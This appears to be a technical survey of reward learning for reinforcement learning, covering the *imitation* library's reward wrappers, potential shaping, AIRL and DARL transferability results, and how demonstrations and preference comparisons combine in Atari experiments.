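Two networks with identical layers can have outputs that mean different things. After preference learning, if one clip's total output is 1 higher than another's, a person would choose it 73% of the time. After GAIL, an output of 1 means a step is 73% likely to be the expert's rather than the policy's. An engineer could copy weights from one network to the other without getting an error, but the numbers wouldn't be on the same scale or measure the same thing.

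### Wrappers and their order

In *imitation*, programmers modify a reward network by putting it inside another network object, called a wrapper. A *forward wrapper* changes the result of `forward`, and therefore everything computed from it. A *predict-processed wrapper* changes only what the policy receives.

Potential shaping has to go inside `forward` because AIRL training needs its gradients. `ShapedRewardNet` adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), where Φ can be a second small neural network that the AIRL loss trains together with the reward. The example in *imitation*'s *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* documentation uses such a shaped network. AIRL later removes the shaping because a shaped reward may stop producing optimal behaviour when the dynamics change, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains.

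Φ doesn't have to come from the reward loss. The tutorial *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari* uses the policy's own estimate of each state's value, to give the agent a more informative reward by encouraging it to move to high-value states.

Normalisation and uncertainty bonuses go outside `forward`. The uncertainty wrapper takes an ensemble's average reward for a step and adds α times the standard deviation of its members' rewards. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, α = −1 gives a cautious reward of 1, and α = +1 gives 3, which encourages the agent to explore. The default, α = 0, leaves the average unchanged.

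Forward wrappers must go on first, closest to the network. A forward wrapper calls `forward` on whatever it wraps, so it would bypass any normalisation inside. If someone normalised a network and then shaped it, the policy would get an unnormalised reward. The library raises an error to prevent this.

GAIL's conversion has the same structure, but the check doesn't apply to it because its class isn't formally a wrapper (a comment in the source suggests making it one). The conversion calls `forward` on the network inside, so it skips any normalisation the user has added. Skipping it may be preferable, since −log(1 − D) only makes sense for the raw logit, but the user gets no warning that the normalisation doesn't affect the policy's reward.

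### Fixing the scale

Ibarz and colleagues had to keep rescaling their network's output. Scale matters partly because some algorithms add an entropy bonus with a fixed weight, so if the network's rewards double, the bonus counts for half as much relative to them. Rewards learned from comparisons tend to grow during training, because the network can only make more confident predictions by widening the gaps between the clips' rewards.

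`NormalizedRewardNet` keeps a running mean and variance of the network's outputs and gives the policy

(r − mean) / √(variance + 0.00001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. The running statistics in *imitation* cover all the batches so far. A version that gives more weight to recent batches is also available, and seems better suited to a network that is still changing. The normaliser in Stable Baselines3, the library that supplies the reinforcement learning algorithms, rescales rewards using an estimate of the return and doesn't subtract the mean, so users familiar with it may expect *imitation* to do the same.

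Normalising inside `forward` would interfere with both losses. In preference learning, it would hold the outputs to a standard deviation of about 1, so training couldn't spread them further apart to make the predicted preferences more confident. In AIRL, it would change f before the discriminator subtracts log π, and the discriminator formula works only if f and log π are on the same scale.

Another option is to fix the reward's zero point during training, since comparisons don't determine it. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's language model training library, describes an extra loss term that pulls the rewards towards zero, with a recommended weight of 0.01. The offset is then part of the network's weights, so users don't have to remember to load a wrapper.

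### Saving and loading

When a user saves a reward network in *imitation*, the file also includes the network's wrappers and their normalisation statistics. The user can later load the reward with or without the wrappers, and this choice can change what a new agent learns.

Suppose the coffee arm's network had a mean output of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 during training. A careful step scores 5 and a clumsy one scores 3. Normalisation turns these scores into +0.5 and −0.5. If every episode has the same length, both versions rank policies in the same order, although a learning algorithm tuned for one may work poorly with the other. If the agent can end the episode early, the ranking can change. An agent that can only manage clumsy steps gets more total reward by continuing if the reward is raw, but by stopping if it is normalised.

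The library's `load_reward` function freezes the running mean and variance by default. If the user instead loads the file directly with PyTorch, the underlying neural-network library, every call to `predict_processed` updates them unless the user turns this off. As a new agent improves, the running mean rises, so a step that earned +0.5 at first might earn nothing later. The reward would then change during an experiment that is supposed to train a relearner on a frozen reward.

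The script for AIRL and GAIL in *imitation* saves two reward networks, one for training and one for testing. For GAIL they are the same object, but for AIRL the code strips every wrapper from the test network. This removes the shaping, as intended, but also any normalisation. A researcher who trains new agents on the two AIRL networks and gets different results can't attribute the difference to shaping alone unless both networks have the same normalisation.

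### Ensembles and episode endings

An ensemble in *imitation* is a kind of reward network, but code can't always use it in place of a single network. According to the documentation, an ensemble's `forward` method "should in general not be used directly". The library defines the ensemble's output as the average of its members' processed rewards, which have no gradients.

The preference code handles ensembles as a special case, training each member separately on its own random resample of the comparisons. The only wrapper it allows around the ensemble is the uncertainty bonus, so a user who wants normalisation has to apply it to each member. The code can also use the members' disagreement to choose which clips to compare next. AIRL and GAIL simply call `forward`, so they can't use the same ensemble unchanged.

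Episode endings cause a subtler problem. GAIL's reward, log(1 + exp L), is positive for every L. Even when the discriminator can't tell the policy from the expert, each step earns log 2, or about 0.69. Without discounting, an episode of 1,000 steps then earns 693, compared with 69 for an episode of 100 steps. If the expert delivers the coffee in 100 steps and the episode ends there, an agent can earn more by delaying the delivery.

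Using log D as the reward makes the reward negative at every step, so an agent that can't yet imitate the expert does best by ending the episode quickly. AIRL and preference learning can produce rewards of either sign, but subtracting the mean makes below-average rewards negative, which again encourages a poorly performing agent to end the episode early.

Because of these biases, Gleave and colleagues, like the *Primer*, advise against testing in environments with variable-length episodes. They say such environments confounded earlier evaluations, and cite a 2019 paper by Kostrikov and colleagues on reward bias in adversarial imitation. By default, Gleave and colleagues' code stops with an error if it finds completed episodes of different lengths. Users can override the check, but the documentation warns that such episodes "leak information about the reward via termination condition".

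For a task with a natural end, like delivering coffee, an engineer can keep the episode running to a fixed length after the delivery. The reward network must then also learn to score a robot arm waiting beside a delivered cup, so the demonstrations or comparisons need to include some of that waiting.

### The benchmarks

Gleave and colleagues tested their algorithms on five simulated robots. They changed the Ant, Hopper and Walker environments so that episodes no longer end early when the robot gets into a bad position. Half Cheetah and Swimmer never end early anyway. Each score below is the environment's true reward, averaged over five training runs with about 50 episodes per run. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions by supervised learning and has no reward network.

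| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 283 | 2,512 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |

AIRL nearly matches the expert on Half Cheetah and Hopper, but it closes only 9% of the gap between the random policy and the expert on Ant, and 28% on Walker. Simple copying does far better on Ant and Walker.

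The researchers point out that the AIRL paper used a custom version of Ant, while they used the standard one, and that nobody had originally tested AIRL on Walker, where it may just perform poorly. That is plausible, but they don't report the obvious check of running their AIRL code on the custom Ant. GAIL shares most of its training code with AIRL and gets 90% of the way to expert performance on the standard Ant. The trouble therefore probably lies in AIRL's different discriminator and the reward derived from it, or in settings that happen to suit GAIL better.

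Small details could well be responsible. Gleave and colleagues cite a 2021 paper, *What matters for adversarial imitation learning?*, in which Orsini and colleagues found that minor implementation choices can have a large effect on performance. The automated tests for Gleave and colleagues' library run 98% of its code, which helps catch bugs but can't show that an algorithm will learn a given task.

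The table also has no scores for preference learning, so it can't show whether one architecture works equally well with both kinds of feedback, which is the most important comparison for sharing a network. Its scores cover only the policies trained alongside the reward networks, not new agents trained on the finished rewards.

### Other libraries

APReL, which Bıyık and colleagues released in 2021, learns from preferences over a small number of features. Gleave and colleagues describe it as having a single Bayesian algorithm that accepts several feedback formats, such as rankings and pairwise choices, and several ways of picking the next question. It does no reinforcement learning. That could well be enough for a robot arm with eight good features and a patient user, but APReL doesn't provide a way to share a neural network between algorithms.

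DI-engine is closer to *imitation*. Its *Source code for ding.reward_model.rnd_reward_model* shows that its reward models share a base class. *trex reward model* describes a model that learns from preferences, and *red irl model* describes one that learns from demonstrations. Both models have methods for collecting data, clearing it and estimating rewards. The estimating method overwrites the reward stored with each transition instead of wrapping the environment. This keeps the policy's code simple, but the original reward is lost unless the user has saved a copy.

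CleanIL (2025) puts nearly all of each algorithm in a single file. This makes an algorithm easier to read from start to finish, but gives up the common interface that lets users swap parts. It covers offline methods, which learn from stored data without a simulator, and some methods that have no explicit reward network. At launch, it had plans to add learning from several types of feedback and testing rewards by training new policies from scratch.

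The evidence on upkeep is uneven and mostly old. In the 2022 comparison, *imitation* had 103 approved code contributions in six months and APReL had none, though APReL's developers had updated it within the previous month. By 2024, *imitation*'s developers had added the Soft Q Imitation Learning algorithm and moved to the newer Gymnasium environment interface. CleanIL's developers wrote in their launch post that *imitation* was the only well-maintained library they could find for this kind of work. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 91 open issues for *imitation* in March 2025, which could mean neglect or heavy use. For anyone choosing between these libraries now, recent commits would be the best first check.

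## What do demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined, and can the architecture settle it?

A reward network can predict every demonstration and still be wrong about what the person wants, because many rewards predict the same demonstrations. Two such rewards may differ only by a constant or a scale factor, which does little harm if episodes have a fixed length. They may also differ by potential shaping, which is harmless in the training environment but can make the reward useless in a new one. Comparisons can remove some of this ambiguity. AIRL is designed to remove it through the structure of the network.

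### Potential shaping

A *potential* Φ gives every state a number. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current one:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Engineers sometimes do this on purpose. If Φ is higher near the goal, the agent gets feedback at every step instead of a single reward at the end, and it may learn faster.

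Over a whole run, the hints cancel. Each state's potential enters the return once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Over a run of T steps, the return changes by only

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a long run with γ below 1, the final state's discounted potential shrinks to nearly zero, and in a task that ends, designers set that state's potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts there. The shaping therefore shifts all their returns by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

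Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also showed that if you don't know the dynamics, no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains.

It follows that demonstrations can't reveal shaping, however many an expert gives in the same environment.

### A blocked corridor

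Suppose an agent starts at S and can reach a goal through a left corridor L or a right corridor R. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 1 both routes are optimal, and the expert happens to go left. Now set the potential Φ to 5 at L and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S → L | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| L → goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
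| S → R | 0 | 0 |
| R → goal | 1 | 1 |

Both routes still have a total reward of 1, so a network that learned the shaped rewards would explain the expert's choices as well as one that learned the true rewards.

Suppose the network takes the state and the action as inputs and has learned that "left" at S is worth 5. Then somebody blocks the left corridor. "Left" now leaves the agent at S, but the network still outputs 5 each time. An agent that pushes against the barrier 100 times collects 500, while walking to the goal through R earns 1. Under the true reward, the agent would go right.

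The error arises because the network has learned where "left" led in the old environment, not because the shaping formula is wrong. If the network calculated the shaping from the state the agent reached, the shaping reward for pushing against the barrier would be Φ(S) − Φ(S) = 0. Adding the next state to the inputs makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the training environment, going left from S and arriving at L always happened together, so the demonstrations can't show whether the 5 belongs to the action or to reaching L.

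The AIRL paper has an even smaller example. Action a leads to state A and action b to state B, and the agent then returns to the start. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A shaped version instead gives +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent trained on the shaped version keeps choosing a, ends up in B, and receives a true reward of −1 every round.

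### What comparisons can reveal

An expert in the blocked world would turn right, which would expose the mistake. Comparisons of short clips can expose it without a second environment.

Neither of the clips S → L and S → R earns any reward, so a person who judges by the reward inside each clip will call them equal, or choose each about half the time. The shaped network scores them 5 and 0, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a 99.3% chance that the person picks S → L. If the answers split evenly, the shaped network's cross-entropy loss is 2.51 per comparison, against 0.69 for the true reward, so training pulls Φ(L) back towards Φ(R).

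This works only because the clips end in different places. With γ = 1, shaping adds Φ(end) − Φ(start) to a clip's total, which cancels when two clips with the same start and end are compared. For example, the complete runs S → L → goal and S → R → goal each score 1 under either reward. If every episode starts at the same point and finishes at the goal, comparing whole episodes gives no more information about the potential than demonstrations do.

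Discounting can give shaping a small effect on comparisons. If the shaping uses γ = 0.99 but the comparison model adds up rewards without discounting, each intermediate visit to a state with potential 5 lowers the total by 0.05. Enough comparisons could in principle reveal this effect, but it is tiny compared with the ordinary inconsistency in people's judgments.

Even comparisons of short clips reveal the potential only in the parts of the environment they cover. A potential has a separate value for every state, so determining it in a world of 1,000 unrelated states takes at least 999 different comparisons. A neural network gives similar states similar scores, so one comparison can correct many states at once. But shaping the network learned from demonstrations can remain wherever no comparison reaches.

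This assumes that people judge a clip by the reward inside it. If they judge by regret, which is how far the clip falls short of the best behaviour, training on their answers adds a potential to the learned reward instead of revealing one already there.

### What each kind of feedback fixes

The table below assumes plentiful and varied data, fixed-length episodes, and, for comparisons, people who follow the summed-reward Bradley–Terry model with γ = 1.

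| Evidence | Constant added to every step | Scale | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who never makes a mistake | Open | Open | Open |
| Demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model | Open | Fixed | Open |
| Comparisons of short clips of equal length | Open | Fixed | Fixed |
| Comparisons of short clips of different lengths | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Comparisons of whole runs with the same start, end and length | Open | Fixed | Open |

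The scale of the reward can be determined only by assuming how reliable people are. Under that assumption, the more often an expert takes the worse of two actions, the smaller the difference in reward between them must be. An expert who never makes a mistake gives no information about scale, and neither does a person who compares clips without error.

Adding a constant to the reward is sometimes equivalent to shaping it with a potential. With γ = 0.99 and episodes that never end, setting Φ = −100 in every state adds 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 to the reward at every step.

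Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of feedback more formally in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the right answer should choose examples for a learner. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake. Each piece of feedback then rules out some weights, and the volume of the set of weights that remain measures the ambiguity.

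Unlimited comparisons provably leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than unlimited demonstrations. A demonstration shows that one run is at least as good as every other run from the same starting state, but does not show how the others rank. Comparisons can rank any two runs, including two bad ones or two with different starting states. Comparisons across starting states matter for shaping because a full run's shaped return depends on the potential of the state where it began.

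With only five pieces of feedback, the order reverses because, as Jeon and colleagues explained, a demonstration implicitly rejects many alternatives at once. This fits the common practice of starting with a few demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons. However, the result applies to an ideal teacher and a reward with a handful of weights, not to a neural network with thousands.

Larian and colleagues also prove that a single environment can leave the reward undetermined however much feedback people give. For example, if a robot arm carries coffee across a table on which every possible path passes an apple at the same distance, no demonstration or comparison on that table can show whether the person cares about the apple. That missing information may matter if the apple is moved.

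Their remedy is to choose the environments as well as the questions. The algorithm first picks environments that can together produce every constraint on the reward available in the training set, then picks feedback within them. They tested it on grid worlds and on small rooms with lava, generating 50 layouts of each and holding back ten for testing. With every type of feedback, the learned reward led to perfect behaviour on the held-out grid worlds and close to perfect behaviour in the held-out lava rooms. Choosing feedback at random, with the same budget, did worse. With demonstrations alone, the algorithm needed an average of only 4.3 grid layouts and 5.5 lava layouts.

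Random comparisons did badly in the lava rooms, even worse than emergency stops, in which the teacher halts the agent partway through a run. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The theoretical advantage of comparisons therefore depends on choosing the right pairs. In these experiments, a teacher who knew the true reward chose those pairs, which real annotation software can't do.

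### AIRL's two-part reward

AIRL tries to deal with the ambiguity without extra feedback or extra environments. It splits f, the network inside its discriminator, into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward, and h is a second network that can absorb any shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

When AIRL has matched the expert, f equals the optimal advantage A*. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, then

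A*(s, a) = r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This has the same form as f, so one solution is g = r and h = V*, the best return available from each state. The AIRL paper proves that this solution is unique up to added constants, provided that the dynamics satisfy a condition on how the states are connected.

The corridors show why. Raising h(L) by 5 in the correct solution raises f for the step S → L by 5, so g(S) must fall by 5 to restore f. But g(S) also enters f for the step S → R, which is then 5 too low unless h(R) rises by 5. h(L) and h(R) must change by the same amount because the agent can reach either L or R from S.

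The paper calls two states *linked* if some state can lead to either one in a single step, or if a chain of such links joins them. Its *decomposability condition* requires all states to be linked. When this condition holds, h and g can each change only by a constant.

If L is the only way out of S, the argument fails. Lowering g(S) by 5 and raising g(L) by 5 then leaves every prediction unchanged, but in a new environment where the agent can wait in L, it would collect the extra 5 at every step. An environment meets the condition if the agent can stay where it is and can eventually get from any state to any other. Every state can then lead to itself or to a neighbour, which links the two. According to the paper, all of its test environments satisfy the condition.

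The restriction on g and the extra network h depend on each other. A network whose only input is the current state gives every action in that state the same value, so without h the discriminator couldn't match the expert. If g also took the action as input, it could give "left" at S a value of 5 by itself, and discarding h would achieve nothing.

### Where the theory overreaches

Two of the paper's more general claims don't hold as stated.

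According to one theorem, any state-only reward that explains the expert in a suitably linked environment will work in all environments, including stochastic ones. The proof requires all the states that can follow s to have the same potential, but when outcomes are random, only the *average* potential has to be the same for each action. Suppose a world has only one action, which moves the agent to a random state. All the states are linked, but the agent behaves the same way under every reward, so observing it can't identify the reward. The theorem about g and h avoids this problem because it assumes deterministic dynamics.

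The other claim is that a reward must depend only on the state to be safe under all dynamics. The proof shows that a reward depending on the action can fail, but the claim also covers rewards that depend on the next state. Potential shaping is a counterexample, because by the 1999 result, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, as long as s′ is the state the agent actually reaches.

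So in theory an engineer could keep h when moving the reward to a new environment. But h is an estimate of V* from the old environment, so it would still reward the agent for heading towards the blocked corridor, which could slow learning. It may also be badly wrong about states that neither the expert nor the policy visited.

### Tests in changed environments

The smallest test in the AIRL paper used randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions. Any action in state 0 gave a reward of 1, and all other rewards were 0. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when its learned reward depended only on the state, but it recovered a shaped advantage when the reward could also depend on the action. Under new random dynamics, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random.

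Random worlds are a favourable case for state-only rewards. A state-only reward can contain shaping only if, in every state, all four actions lead to the same average potential. This condition gives 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials, and in general only a constant potential satisfies them all.

In the next test, a maze, a point had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a goal during training, and round the right side in the test environment. A new agent reached the goal consistently only with AIRL's state-only reward. The state-action rewards encouraged agents to take the old path, which was now blocked, much as in the corridor example.

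In the hardest test, AIRL learned a reward from the four-legged Ant running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy from the learned reward. The original robot ran sideways. The new one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. Scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | Score on the disabled Ant |
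|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the whole-run method | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the whole-run method | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy moved over unchanged | −58.8 |

AIRL with a state-action reward also failed to make the robot move forwards. The whole-run method, AIRL's 2016 predecessor, failed even with a state-only reward, so restricting the inputs doesn't help if the algorithm can't learn a good reward.

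The learned reward partly transferred, since the robot found a new gait, but the score of 130.3 is well under half of what the same learning algorithm achieved with the true reward. The network g in these experiments was only a linear function of the state, while h had two hidden layers. A linear g can represent little shaping, so the result doesn't show that a large reward network would transfer equally well.

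*oIRL* (2020) reports new AIRL scores on altered Ants: 134.3 with one leg shortened, against 335.4 for training on the true reward, and −11.6 with all the legs doubled in length, against 142.9. The experiment moved the trained *policy* to the new robot and measured its performance, so it tests how well an existing gait works on a changed body. It is not a replication, because it doesn't test whether the learned reward can teach a new gait.

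### The price of a state-only reward

A state-only reward can penalise a tilted cup but not a jerky motor command. The AIRL paper measured how much this restriction hurts performance on ordinary imitation tasks, where the environment doesn't change, with 50 demonstrations for each algorithm.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
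| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

The score falls slightly on Swimmer, moderately on Ant and by more than half on Half Cheetah. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The true reward's penalty for effort, which depends on the action, may be part of the cause, but it can't be the only one because the standard versions of Ant and Swimmer have such a penalty too.

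Adding the previous action to the state can recover some of what is missing, because the reward can then penalise a jerky command one step late. The theorem also applies to the enlarged state, provided the dynamics link all the enlarged states.

### Does the condition on the dynamics hold in practice?

Several groups have reported that rewards learned with AIRL transfer poorly, and some blamed the decomposability condition for being unrealistic. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) defend the method in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the condition with one about P, the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states. They claim that a state-only reward is correct up to a constant if P minus the identity matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

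The claim fails for a circular track on which the only action is to move forwards. The matrix has the required rank, but the expert behaves the same way under every reward, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward. The error is in the proof, which should solve (P − I)f = b, where b is the difference between the learned and true rewards. Instead, it sets b to zero, which assumes the conclusion. The original condition handles this case correctly, because no two states on the track share a predecessor.

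Zhang and colleagues then use random matrix theory to show that the rank condition almost always holds when the number of states is large. A separate weakness is that this argument treats the transition probabilities as random draws, so an agent can jump from any state to almost any other. Robots and mazes don't work like this. When Zhang and colleagues added barriers to their simulated matrices, the match with the theory got worse as the barriers got wider.

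Their experiments are more useful than the theorem. They suspected that many of the failures came from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the reward. In the original environment they used PPO, which learns only from experience collected by the current policy. In the new environment they used SAC, which reuses stored experience and needs less of it. They tested this combination on three changes of maze and two changes to the Ant's legs, with five runs each. On all five changes, it performed close to SAC trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC in the original environment transferred badly.

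This suggests some of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5 in the original Ant test could come from how the rewards were optimised. It is weaker evidence for discarding h, because the published pseudocode trains the new agent on the discriminator's full logit, which includes the shaping term.

### DARL: hiding the dynamics from the reward

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) introduces DARL, a method for learning transferable rewards that can still depend on the action. A state-action network can learn shaping only if it can predict where the action leads, so DARL tries to remove the information needed for that prediction from the network's input.

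One small network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only the two codes. The encoders are separate because a joint encoder could compute the next state internally. Another network is trained to predict the next state from the codes. The encoders are trained both to help the discriminator and to make this prediction fail, and a weight η sets the balance between the two objectives.

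DARL also saves a copy of the discriminator every five iterations, about 100 in all, and averages their rewards. Late in training, a discriminator has been trained only on good policies for many iterations, and it may no longer recognise bad ones.

The researchers tested DARL on four simulated robots, varying gravity between roughly half and twice its normal strength. They trained new policies on each learned reward and measured *reward consistency*, the share of policy updates that improved the policy under both the learned and true rewards or under neither. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

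| | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

New agents trained on DARL's reward scored about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on the other methods' rewards mostly learned nothing. AIRL did much worse here than in its own paper.

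The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. DARL used its ensemble, while AIRL and GAIL used only their final discriminators, so some of the gap is due to forgetting rather than shaping. DARL's reward, like GAIL's, is also positive at every step, which favours staying upright in the three tasks that can end early. But DARL did just as well on Half Cheetah, which can't end early. Consistency is also a flawed measure because each method is scored on the policies that its own reward produced, and the two rewards agree more easily when the policy improves steadily.

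The best evidence for hiding the dynamics from the reward comes from a Half Cheetah test that turned off the hiding by setting η to zero but kept the ensemble. A new agent could still learn from the resulting reward under normal gravity, but it learned nothing when gravity changed.

DARL has no theorem like AIRL's, and its aim partly conflicts with itself. The coffee arm's current position predicts its position a moment later very well, so an encoder that removed everything useful for predicting the next state would have to remove the current state too. Luo and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to η: too low a value leaves the dynamics in, and too high a value removes information that the reward needs. Choosing η well requires testing the reward in a changed environment, which an engineer with a single robot and no true reward may not be able to do.

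### Does the split help with comparisons?

AIRL, DARL and the 2024 defence of AIRL all learned from demonstrations, so they offer no direct evidence about whether g and h are useful in preference learning. According to the theory, the answer depends on how people judge clips.

If people judge by summed reward, short comparisons already fix the potential, so the split is unnecessary, and it can also do harm. Suppose a person rewards the coffee arm for progress towards the goal, measured as the drop in distance from one step to the next. With γ = 1, this is exactly a difference in potential, with Φ equal to minus the distance. If g takes only the arm's position as input, it can't represent progress, so h will learn it instead. When the engineer discards h, the new agent gets no reward for moving towards the goal.

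If people judge by regret, the network learns A* from their comparisons, as it does from demonstrations in AIRL. The same equation then applies, so under the same conditions g recovers the true reward up to a constant, and discarding h removes a real fault.

The AIRL and DARL experiments don't cover one natural design for a network trained on both kinds of feedback. The AIRL loss would use the whole of f, because the discriminator has to match the expert's choice of actions, and the comparison loss would use g alone. Comparisons of short clips would then determine the potential that the demonstrations leave open, and g could take the action as an input without absorbing shaping terms, at least in the parts of the environment that the clips cover. This works only if people judge clips by the reward inside them. If they judge by regret, the comparisons should go through f as well, and g would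 again have to depend only on the state.

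## How is a reward network passed from one training procedure to another, and does this save feedback?

Demonstrations can reduce the number of comparisons people need to make. In the best-known test, on Atari games, they roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given score. But much of that saving probably came from training the policy on the demonstrations, and less from what the reward network learned from them. There is weaker evidence that copying a trained reward network's weights from one procedure to the other saves feedback. In the closest thing to a controlled test, a network pretrained on a demonstration usually did worse than one that started from random weights.

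Engineers can connect the two procedures in four ways:

| Method | What carries over | What starts afresh | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn demonstrations into comparisons | Recordings, but no weights | The whole reward network | False labels, especially if the expert is poor |
| Train on both kinds of data together | One set of weights throughout | Nothing | The two losses conflict, or one swamps the other |
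| Train on one kind, then continue on the other | All the reward network's weights | The optimiser's running averages and the policy's value estimates | The network forgets the first lesson, or can't unlearn it |
| Share only an encoder | The early layers | The last layers, which produce the reward | The early layers lack something the reward needs |

### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

The simplest way to use a demonstration in preference learning is to cut a clip from it, pair it with a clip of the agent, and label the expert's clip as better. The label goes into the same dataset as people's preference labels, so the loss and the network don't change.

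Ibarz and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games. Their reward network saw only the screen, with the score blanked out. A full run went as follows:

1. The policy learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester.
2. The policy played, and the software cut clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, from its play. An annotator compared 500 pairs of them.
3. In some runs, the software also paired each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the expert's clip as better. This gave 1,000 extra labels for no extra work.
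4. The reward network trained on all the labels. The policy then trained on the demonstrations again, this time with the network's rewards.
5. The policy played for 50 million steps. After every 100,000 steps, the annotator compared more clips and the reward network trained on them, up to a total of 6,800 answers.

Other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 answers. Every run with demonstrations trained the policy on them until the end of the run. Only the runs with automatic labels also trained the reward network on the demonstrations.

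With demonstrations and comparisons together, the agents beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. Demonstrations helped most where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Points are rare in these games, so most pairs of clips show no scoring, and the network learns very little from the answer "equal". Demonstrations brought the policy to parts of the game where something happened. In Q\*bert, agents played better with demonstrations and 1,133 answers than with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, helped significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them.

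The results were less impressive in easier games. These are average scores with 6,800 answers:

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

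The score fell in three of the six games, though Ibarz and colleagues consider the harm clear only in Enduro, where the agents easily beat the expert. When they gradually switched off the imitation loss, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents still depended on it.

### How much human time did the demonstrations save?

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed for the same performance. They assume that a person gives 750 answers an hour, so 6,800 answers take about nine hours, and halving that saves about four and a half. At 15 steps a second, the demonstrations took between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Q\*bert) to record. This is less than the time they saved, although it doesn't count the time the tester spent becoming good at the games.

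The factor of two is only a rough measure of how many answers the demonstrations replace, because more answers don't reliably lead to better play. Without demonstrations, doubling the answers from 3,400 to 6,800 lowered the score from 4,000 to 3,000 in Beamrider and from 7,800 to 5,800 in Q\*bert.

The runs with and without automatic labels both trained the policy on the demonstrations, so comparing them shows what the reward network contributed. The labels improved play in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but made no significant difference in most games. They worsened play in Breakout because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind the wall. The reward network therefore accounts for some of the saving, but mainly in games where the agent would otherwise find almost nothing to learn from.

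These figures come from a program that answered according to the true game score. When contractors answered instead, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, and they sometimes had a different goal in mind. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues did not combine human answers with automatic labels, so how those labels affect people's workload is unknown.

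Giving the network the agent's action as an input made no difference, and neither did asking for comparisons between two expert clips or using an ensemble to choose which clips to compare.

### Choosing what the expert is better than

Automatically labeling the expert's clip as better than the agent's is a guess, and it is wrong if, for example, the expert pauses for two seconds while the agent scores a point. Ibarz and colleagues limited the effect of wrong labels by pairing expert clips only with the agent's earliest play and by assuming that one answer in ten is random.

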